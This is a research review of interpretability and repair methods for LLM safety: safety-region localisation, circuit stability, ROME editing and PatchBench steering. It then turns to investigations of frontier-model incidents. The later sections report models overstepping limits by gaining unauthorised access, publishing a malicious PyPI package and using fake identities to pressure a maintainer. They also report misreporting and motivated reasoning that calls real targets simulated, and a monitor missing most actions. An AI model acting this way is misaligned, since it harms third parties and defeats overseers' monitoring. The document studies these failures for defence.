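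Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for finding a model's "safety region", the parameters that most influence its safety. Like activation patching, these methods are used to support claims that a particular part of the model is responsible for refusal.

One approach scores individual weights by their effect on either the loss for refusals (SNIP) or a layer's output (Wanda). SafeNeuron tests neurons by removing them and selects those that matter for every harmful query. NLSR selects the largest values in the small matrices that safety fine-tuning adds to a model. SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers.

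Li and colleagues applied each method to ten datasets of harmful requests and compared the resulting regions by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = components found in every search / components found in at least one search

If two searches each return 100 components and share 80, the intersection is 80, the union is 120 and the IoU is 0.67. If ten searches share the same 80 and each adds 20 that no other search found, the union grows to 280 and the IoU falls to 0.29.

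The ranges below cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs. For the last column, the researchers removed everything that the same method also rated important for harmless requests.

| Method | IoU of ten regions | IoU without parts used for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
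| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

SafeLayer is missing because Li and colleagues could not reproduce its final stage or identify a unique set of layers with it.

They conclude that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset. The first column alone supports this only weakly, because ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have almost nothing in common. As the example shows, an IoU of 0.29 can occur even when a shared core makes up 80% of every region. The last column is more damaging because overlap falls when the shared parts are removed, which means the stable core consists disproportionately of weights and neurons that also matter for ordinary requests.

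The result also depends on how much the datasets differ. Nine of the ten came from the same source and were nearly identical in average meaning. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, adding the last of these nine lowered the IoU in the final column by only 3.3%, which made the searches appear to have converged. When the researchers reversed the order and added the tenth dataset last, the IoU fell by 23.7%. An investigator who checks a localisation only on more prompts from the same collection could therefore be falsely reassured.

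### A method that finds the same neurons

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher stability. The method records each MLP neuron's strongest activation on a prompt, trains a linear probe on these activations to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, and keeps the neurons with unusually large positive weights. Across ten models, the selected sets of neurons overlapped by 76.8% on average when only the probe's random seed changed, and by 90.2% when the harmful dataset changed. In six of the models, the overlap after changing the dataset was above 90%.

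The overlap measure is the same as IoU, but NeST compares two harmful datasets instead of ten. It uses the same benign prompts, which are reasoning questions, for both, so half of the contrast never changes. Because probes are observational, a neuron that responds to words about weapons might appear in every search even if the model doesn't use it to refuse.

Changing the seed altered the selection more than changing the harmful prompts did, which is odd. With thousands of neurons available, many probes can separate the prompts equally well, and the seed can determine which one training produces. If both dataset runs used the same seed, that may explain some of their 90.2% overlap. Varying the seed and the dataset together would be a better test.

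### Circuits that depend on how researchers test them

Studies of circuits have found similar instability with methods much closer to patching. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six choices behind any such test:

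- the size of the units, such as heads or SAE features
- whether to ablate whole units, single connections or longer paths
- the replacement value, such as zero or an average
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a normal run or restore a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

The examples given for these choices combine into 384 possible tests, although some combinations may make little sense. No two published studies in the comparison made all the same choices, so their conclusions about a circuit can differ because of the tests they used rather than because of conflicting evidence about the model.

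Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary when the method stays the same. They calculated the exact noising effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the name task and found that a connection's effect varied greatly between prompts. They also repeated automated searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and tried paraphrased prompts, different noise and different settings. In GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, almost all of these changes produced substantially different circuits.

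The final selection step can magnify small differences. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.051 and 0.049, each measured with a standard error of 0.005, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If the errors are independent, the weaker connection will be selected about 39% of the time. Repeating the analysis could therefore produce a different circuit even if the model and the connections' true effects had not changed.

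Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, showed that a better score reduces some of this variation. The standard method, EAP-IG, is a form of attribution patching that moves the input gradually from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients along the way. It gives every step equal weight, even if the activation hardly moves in some of them. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

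EAP-IG score = total change in activation × average gradient

CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient × change in activation during the step)

For example, if an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in one step, where the gradient is 2, and from 0.9 to 1 in the next, where the gradient is 0, EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. CEAP gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is the true change in the output if the gradient is constant within each step. When Wu, Tonin and Cevher searched for circuits using four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits from CEAP overlapped across samples at least about as much as those from EAP-IG.

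Better scoring did not remove the effect of wording. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences testing whether a verb agrees with its subject. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Averaging over both groups could therefore produce a circuit that describes neither. Jailbreaks vary much more in form than these sentences do, so a patching result from one roleplay text may not apply to another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can express the task in unlimited ways.

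### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits that overlap little may still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The task stayed the same, but the tokens varied in how common they were in the models' training data. Three searches in each of five conditions gave 15 circuits per model, or 75 in total.

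The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between the conditions gave no reliable sign that the models processed rare and common tokens differently.

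A null result is convincing only if the test could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall, and the researchers' method detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed very small differences, or differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

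Many studies test a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Safety regions need the same kind of transfer test, in which the region found with one dataset is ablated and refusals are measured on a second dataset. If refusals fall as much as they do when the second dataset's own region is ablated, the two regions may be interchangeable despite their low IoU. If they fall less, the localisation applies only to the kind of prompt that produced it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher's two groups of circuits also need this test, because overlap figures alone can't show that their mechanisms differ.

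### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

A component can also fail to replicate because it was never important, since a large scan produces some apparent effects by chance. If none of 1,024 heads has a real effect and each head's average score has a standard error of 0.0125, the highest score will still be around 0.04. That score will look like a real effect if the experimenter reports it from the same prompts used in the scan.

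One safeguard is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of heads, would require an effect of about 4.1 standard errors, or 0.051. The other is to choose the head on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another, where a head whose first result was due to chance will average zero. The new prompts must not have influenced earlier decisions, a condition that Chowdhury and colleagues' roleplay study only partly met. They should also vary in whatever the claim is meant to cover. For example, testing new requests inside the same jailbreak text can't show that a head matters for other jailbreaks.

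Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers formal guarantees for such measurements. The experimenter first declares the population of prompts and interventions that the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1. With n independent tests and an error rate δ, the true average lies within this distance of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ:

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

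For 256 tests and a 5% error rate, the bound on the distance between the measured and true averages is 0.085, so a measured average of 0.40 supports a true average between about 0.32 and 0.48. Using the Bonferroni correction to cover 1,024 heads at once increases the bound to 0.14.

This interval is valid only if the experimenter fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good will be wrong too often. Asiaee therefore provides wider intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. The simplest version gives a distance of 0.17 after 256 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that accounts for how much the scores vary cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

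The framework also lets the experimenter test suspected failures more often without distorting the average. If a type of intervention makes up 1% of the declared population but 10% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of 0.1.

The guarantee covers only the average score in the declared population, not other prompts, and it doesn't show that the score measures what the investigator cares about. For example, Asiaee's score for activation patching counts every negative effect as 0. If a head has a normalised effect of +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half, its average effect is zero but its average score is 0.15, and enough tests would certify that score as positive. Rescaling the effects to fit between 0 and 1, instead of setting negative ones to 0, would avoid this problem.

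### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

A localisation that replicates should be useful for repair. The best-known attempt to show this is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

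They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one weight matrix in an MLP block as a memory. A vector k representing the subject goes in, and a vector v representing what the model knows about it comes out. To change a fact, ROME searches for an output v* that makes the model give the new answer, then alters the matrix W so that k produces v*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

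C records which inputs the matrix usually receives, so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible. Λ is the required change in output, suitably scaled. For example, suppose C has no effect and W turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 3). Changing the output for (1, 0) to (5, 1) adds (3, 1) to it and leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged.

Meng and colleagues tested edits that inserted 7,500 false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one almost 100% of the time on the original wording and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. For related subjects that should not have changed, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, close to where tracing had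 found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation that these layers store the facts.

### Does tracing predict the best layer to edit?

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing an individual fact predicts where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit.

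"Does Localization Inform Editing?" measured the tracing effect for each fact at nine layers of GPT-J and applied the editing method ROME separately at each one. It scored each edit by how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing identifies the right place to edit, larger tracing effects should go with higher scores. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

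Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from each kind of information:

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing where tracing located a fact therefore added almost nothing to a general rule about which layers are easy to edit.

These figures exaggerate the contrast because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left few failures at the other layers for tracing to predict. But this can't explain the whole result. The researchers also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage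 points more. Tracing helped most with a task that closely imitated it, in which the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues argue that locating information and choosing where to edit are different problems. Tracing shows which states carry enough information to restore an answer in one forward pass. An edit only needs to add a signal strong enough to outweigh that information, and because of the residual stream, it can do this from many layers. Tracing can therefore locate the information correctly and still be a poor guide to editing. A successful edit is likewise not good evidence for a localisation, because an edit elsewhere might have worked just as well.

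A large effect in activation patching also doesn't establish that a head's own weights need editing. As in cross-model patching, the head's output may differ only because its input did. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a component's own weights by copying those weights, instead of the activations, from a fine-tuned model into the original, where the component still receives the original model's input.

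Sun and colleagues studied models trained to follow instructions, measuring how far each weight patch moved the original model's internal state towards a direction associated with instruction-following. Components in early layers seemed to supply the signal, attention heads in the middle layers collected it, and later components turned it into an answer. The researchers then used these measurements to decide how much of each component to keep when merging specialised models, and got the best average performance of the methods they compared. This is some evidence that locating a behaviour in the weights can guide changes to a model, but nobody yet knows whether this would work for refusal failures.

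### Changing a model's safety

Attempts to use located safety regions have had mixed results. Li and colleagues' review of earlier work describes two studies in which freezing the located region during later fine-tuning preserved the model's safety, and a third in which freezing did not.

NeST appears to be a clear success. Behrouzi and colleagues grouped the selected neurons by how similarly they responded to prompts and trained one shared change for each group, leaving all other weights unchanged. Across ten text models, the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, close to the 1.0% achieved by fine-tuning every weight.

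This shows that training the selected neurons is enough to repair the model, but not that those neurons caused the failures. ROME also worked at many layers where tracing found little effect, and training can likewise change behaviour through parts of a model that played no role in producing it. Loosening the selection rule to include neurons with weaker probe scores lowered the jailbreak success rate further, to 0.54%, while restricting it to the highest-ranked neurons raised the rate to 3.7%. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much the selection contributes.

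The repaired models refused only 0.9% of benign prompts, but the prompts were reasoning questions from the same collection as the benign training examples. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how a banned chemical weapon affects the body, would be a harder test.

### PatchBench

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a test with such questions. They use "patch" to mean a repair. The four methods they compare steer the model by adding a vector to its activations rather than copying activations from another run.

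The benchmark consists of failures that real models produced. Canesse and colleagues started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, kept 15,314 after manual filtering and gave them to eight open models. A classifier found 6,380 answers that were unsafe and fulfilled the request. Another model compared these answers in pairs to rank them by harmfulness, and the researchers reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand. They kept 50 per model, or 400 in total.

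For each failure, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants of the original prompt, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten benign prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five that reused its harmful words. A well-repaired model should refuse the original prompt and its harmful variants but not the benign prompts. The table averages results for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

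| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts not refused | Fall in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| AST: always adds a refusal direction | 90.2% | 51.5% | 16.5 points |
| CAST: adds it only if the prompt seems harmful | 72.5% | 80.3% | 1.3 points |
| AdaSteer: adjusts the strength to the prompt | 85.3% | 83.1% | 6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer: learns a change that should vanish on benign prompts | 79.8% | 89.7% | 7.0 points |

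The method that stopped the most harmful answers also made the models refuse almost half of the similar benign prompts. General tests can miss this kind of damage. With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, but its refusal rate on benign prompts rose by 26.3 points. The trade-off also varies between models. AST was among the gentlest methods on the much larger Llama-4-Scout, which refused 62.5% of harmful prompts and only 5.5% of benign ones.

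Even without a repair, the models refused 30.4% of the harmful prompts after small changes in wording, although they had answered every original. An investigator who patches one failed prompt may therefore be studying something specific to its wording, and should check whether the same patch works on close variants.

The benign scores may be too high because the benchmark counts any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is wrong or incoherent. The drops in MMLU scores suggest that some answers did get worse.

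PatchBench can't show whether finding the cause of a failure helps to repair it. The researchers chose in advance to steer mainly the middle layers and tuned the steering strength on other prompts, so none of the repairs depended on locating the components behind a particular failure. To test whether locating the components helps, they could apply the same kind of change, at the same strength, to the located components and to others at a similar depth. If the located components matter, changing them should stop more of the harmful variants than changing the others, with the same number of unnecessary refusals.

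## Investigations of real incidents in frontier models

PatchBench tests failures that occur within a single prompt and answer. The most serious failures that developers investigated in 2026 lasted for hours, and the investigators learned most by editing transcripts rather than activations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises that an outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

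Anthropic was most worried by the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this as what the model believed and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, it withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

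The right fix depends on what the model believed. If it wrongly believed the targets weren't real, better judgement of evidence might have prevented the attack. If it suspected they were real and carried on, training would have to change what it is willing to do.

### Reasoning and follow-up questions

Anthropic's researchers read the model's chain of thought, paused the transcript to ask the model questions, read its activations with interpretability tools, and edited the transcript to see whether the model would act differently. They trusted the first two methods most because researchers have the most experience interpreting their results. But both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately, which was in dispute.

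To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, the researchers showed separate copies of it the tool outputs from the run (the text returned after each action). The copies saw one output at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and classified 79% of the outputs as likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three actions, or about 1%. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

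The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it. But this explains little of the gap, since leaving out the 27% raises the 1% only to about 1.5%. The prompt's false statement about internet access may explain more, because it gave the model a reason to doubt signs of a real network. Anthropic concludes that the model could recognise the evidence but that its context biased how it interpreted that evidence.

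Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, only about 15% did. The share fell almost to zero after the first compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier transcript to save space, and rose to about 40% after the second.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when a question was described as a private note that the operators would not see, up from 13% without that description. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. At least some of these contradictory answers must misreport what the model believed, and the answers alone don't show which.

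### Resampling an edited transcript

In resampling, researchers cut a transcript at a chosen action, change some of the text before it, and let the model continue many times. They count how often the model takes the action they are studying. When a continuation lasts several turns, another model simulates the tool outputs, so nothing reaches a real system.

At action 67, Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package. Anthropic's researchers altered the output before this point to make the network look more real or more fake, for example by changing certificate details. When the evidence pointed to a real network, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

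In mediation analysis, the evidence is the treatment, the stated belief is a possible mediator, and the action is the outcome. The evidence changed the model's stated belief a great deal but hardly changed its actions, so its stated doubts probably did not determine what it did. The belief could still matter above some level of certainty. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, uploads by the original route fell to 0%, although in 22% of continuations the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

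In a second incident, an internal research model attacked an unrelated company, then stopped by itself when it recognised the company's name. The researchers resampled from that point. In some conditions they also prefilled the model's reasoning, which means they wrote the beginning of it themselves.

| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which the model backed off within ten turns |
|---|---|
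| none | 5.5% |
| company's details made to look fake | 0% |
| reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| reasoning begins by stating that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| reasoning begins by stating that the environment is real | 100% |

The first row shows that one transcript can be misleading. The model stopped in the original run, but it usually continued when rerun from the same point. If each stretch of ten turns had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, about 43% of runs would stop within 100 turns. If the model's decisions were strongly correlated, many runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

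The neutral statement is a control, like a random direction in a steering experiment. It raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so 14% is the fair baseline for the last row. The difference is still very large, and for this model, a written statement that the target was real was enough to stop the attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It acted against the target in about 69% of unedited continuations, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A banner prohibiting access lowered the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read data. A note in the user's turn prohibiting access lowered the rate to zero. The model's actions thus appear to have depended much more on whether access seemed permitted than on whether the target was real.

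The position of an edit can matter as much as its content. When a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing in the context, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects momentum, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already been following it. Part of the effect could also come from the edit itself, because if those three turns were written without the reminder, the edited transcript shows the model ignoring it three times.

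### Editing text compared with editing activations

Resampling is a causal intervention, but it measures the total effect of changing the input text. Activation patching is meant to divide that effect among the model components that carry it.

Investigators of an incident often need the total effect first. Resampling measures whole actions instead of one token's logit, and its results are in terms people understand, such as permission or realism. It also avoids the OR-circuit problem, because editing a warning changes the input to every head that could pass it on.

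The method can't show where in the model a decision happens, so a developer can't use it to learn whether the model failed to detect the danger or failed to act on it. A researcher may also start the model's reasoning with a sentence it would never write, just as a patch may create an activation that never occurs in normal use. The rest of the transcript stays in place, and any harmful actions the model has already taken may encourage it to continue.

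Anthropic obtained one of the clearest results by deleting text from a monitor's input. It tested whether an existing monitor, a model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, but about 50% when the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the user turns, tool calls and results. Evidently, the monitor had missed many of the actions because of the written claim that everything was simulated. The experiment did not identify any component of the monitor, because the researchers wanted to know which part of the input caused the failure.

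### Activation readouts

Anthropic also used two tools to check Mythos 5's activations for signs of doubt missing from its written output. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph describing what it seems to represent. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word in ordinary text.

According to the template lens, words of uncertainty such as "probably" were elevated slightly more often in sentences where the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of token positions) than in a matched control (8.2%). The NLA's descriptions contained a similar hint. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the NLA's description indicated that it was real, although the surrounding text did not.

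The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA produces such descriptions when a model really is in a simulation. NLAs can also invent content. In the model's answers to follow-up questions, NLAs described 103 of 2,430 denials of harm (4%) as rationalisations, but Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text.

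Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and says they weakly suggest a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. Anthropic had been more confident in its system card for Mythos 5, which reported that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions in tests were transgressive. The two conclusions are compatible, because recognising that an action breaks a rule is different from recognising that its victim is real.

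### Why patching is difficult here

Like probes, the NLA and the template lens can't show whether a "this is real" signal affected what the model did. Patching could test that, but a run like this one doesn't fit the usual procedure.

The Mythos 5 transcript has almost 1,900 actions, and there is no matching run in which the model read the same text and behaved well. A run that diverged at action 67 would contain different text from then on, so its later token positions would not match the original's. Each action is also many tokens long. The replies came from real systems, which an experimenter could not responsibly attack again.

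The length of the run also creates redundancy in the text. Late in the run, the model had already called its environment a simulation many times, and later tokens could attend to any of those statements that compaction had not removed. The statements may act like the heads in the OR circuit, where any one is enough, so patching the activations at one of them might change nothing even if the idea they all expressed was keeping the attack going.

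Studying a single decision would be more practical, and the resampling experiments already provide prompt pairs for it. The line that prevented the upload is a better candidate than the pair with real-looking and fake-looking evidence, which would be a poor choice for explaining the action because the model acted about equally often in both cases. An experimenter could replace the line with a neutral one of the same length, patch between the two versions in both directions, and look for the components that carry the warning to the decision.

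Another option is OpenAI's latent attribution, which needs no edited text. At action 67, the model left the exercise in some continuations of the unedited transcript but not in others. Latent attribution could treat the whole transcript as the prompt and rank the features that favoured leaving, as candidates for an intervention.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify its actions, but found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in about 2–4% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes. They did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence that training did not steadily reward them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

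The most direct evidence comes from changing the training. The researchers took a checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning and trained a copy of it with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for giving up. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the new copy about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1.

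Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the final model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The experiment supports the claim that such training reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't show where the bias came from, just as successfully editing a fact in a model doesn't show where the fact was stored.

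### The UK AI Security Institute incident

Another incident involving Mythos 5 occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and found no harm from the actions.

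In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated that case for AISI by editing text. They took the summary that compaction would produce just before the model submitted its code, and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the situation.

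With about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 clarifications, it still went on with the attack in all 25 continuations. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it went on with the attack in 3 of 25 (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%).

This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the PyPI upload, but differences between the experiments could explain it. Anthropic placed its line in the latest tool output, before the model had committed to its plan, and counted only uploads by one route. Järviniemi and colleagues placed theirs in a summary of work already under way and also counted preparations for an attack. If momentum matters as much as the scope reminders suggest, the AISI model's much greater momentum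 could account for some of the discrepancy.

The gap between what the model answered and what it did should also be interpreted cautiously, because the question prompts the model to think about harm, which nothing asks it to do when it attacks. The gap depended on the question's wording too. When the researchers asked whether a real person would be harmed, six of seven models often attacked despite saying yes. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

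Järviniemi and colleagues describe the model's behaviour as motivated reasoning. They identified 15 invalid arguments in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One common argument was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers use these too. Some one-sidedness is to be expected, since the maintainer was real and it is easier to argue validly for a true conclusion. Stronger evidence of motivated reasoning is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

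### Testing the role of evaluation awareness

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The two newer models also recognised much more often that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or better at noticing tests.

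Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news account of the two October assessments, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have helped the newer models behave better.

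To test whether a model behaves differently because it recognises an evaluation, changing its activations is more promising than editing the text. A simulated scenario may contain clues that the researchers haven't noticed and so can't remove. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment in which researchers inhibited internal representations of evaluation awareness and compared the effects with those of random controls. Misaligned behaviour increased in some of the tests. Anthropic also used feature steering in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview.

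Researchers could apply the same design to Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5 in AISI's scenarios. If inhibiting evaluation awareness brought back more attacks than random changes of the same size, awareness of the test was probably restraining the model. If it didn't, better training would be a more likely explanation, but the model might also represent its suspicion of being tested in directions the experiment left intact.

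The researchers would also have to separate two similar ideas. These models seem to be more careful when they suspect a test of alignment, but less careful when they believe that the targets are simulated. A direction estimated by comparing tests with real use could contain both ideas. Inhibiting it might then remove both, and the opposite effects on behavior could cancel.
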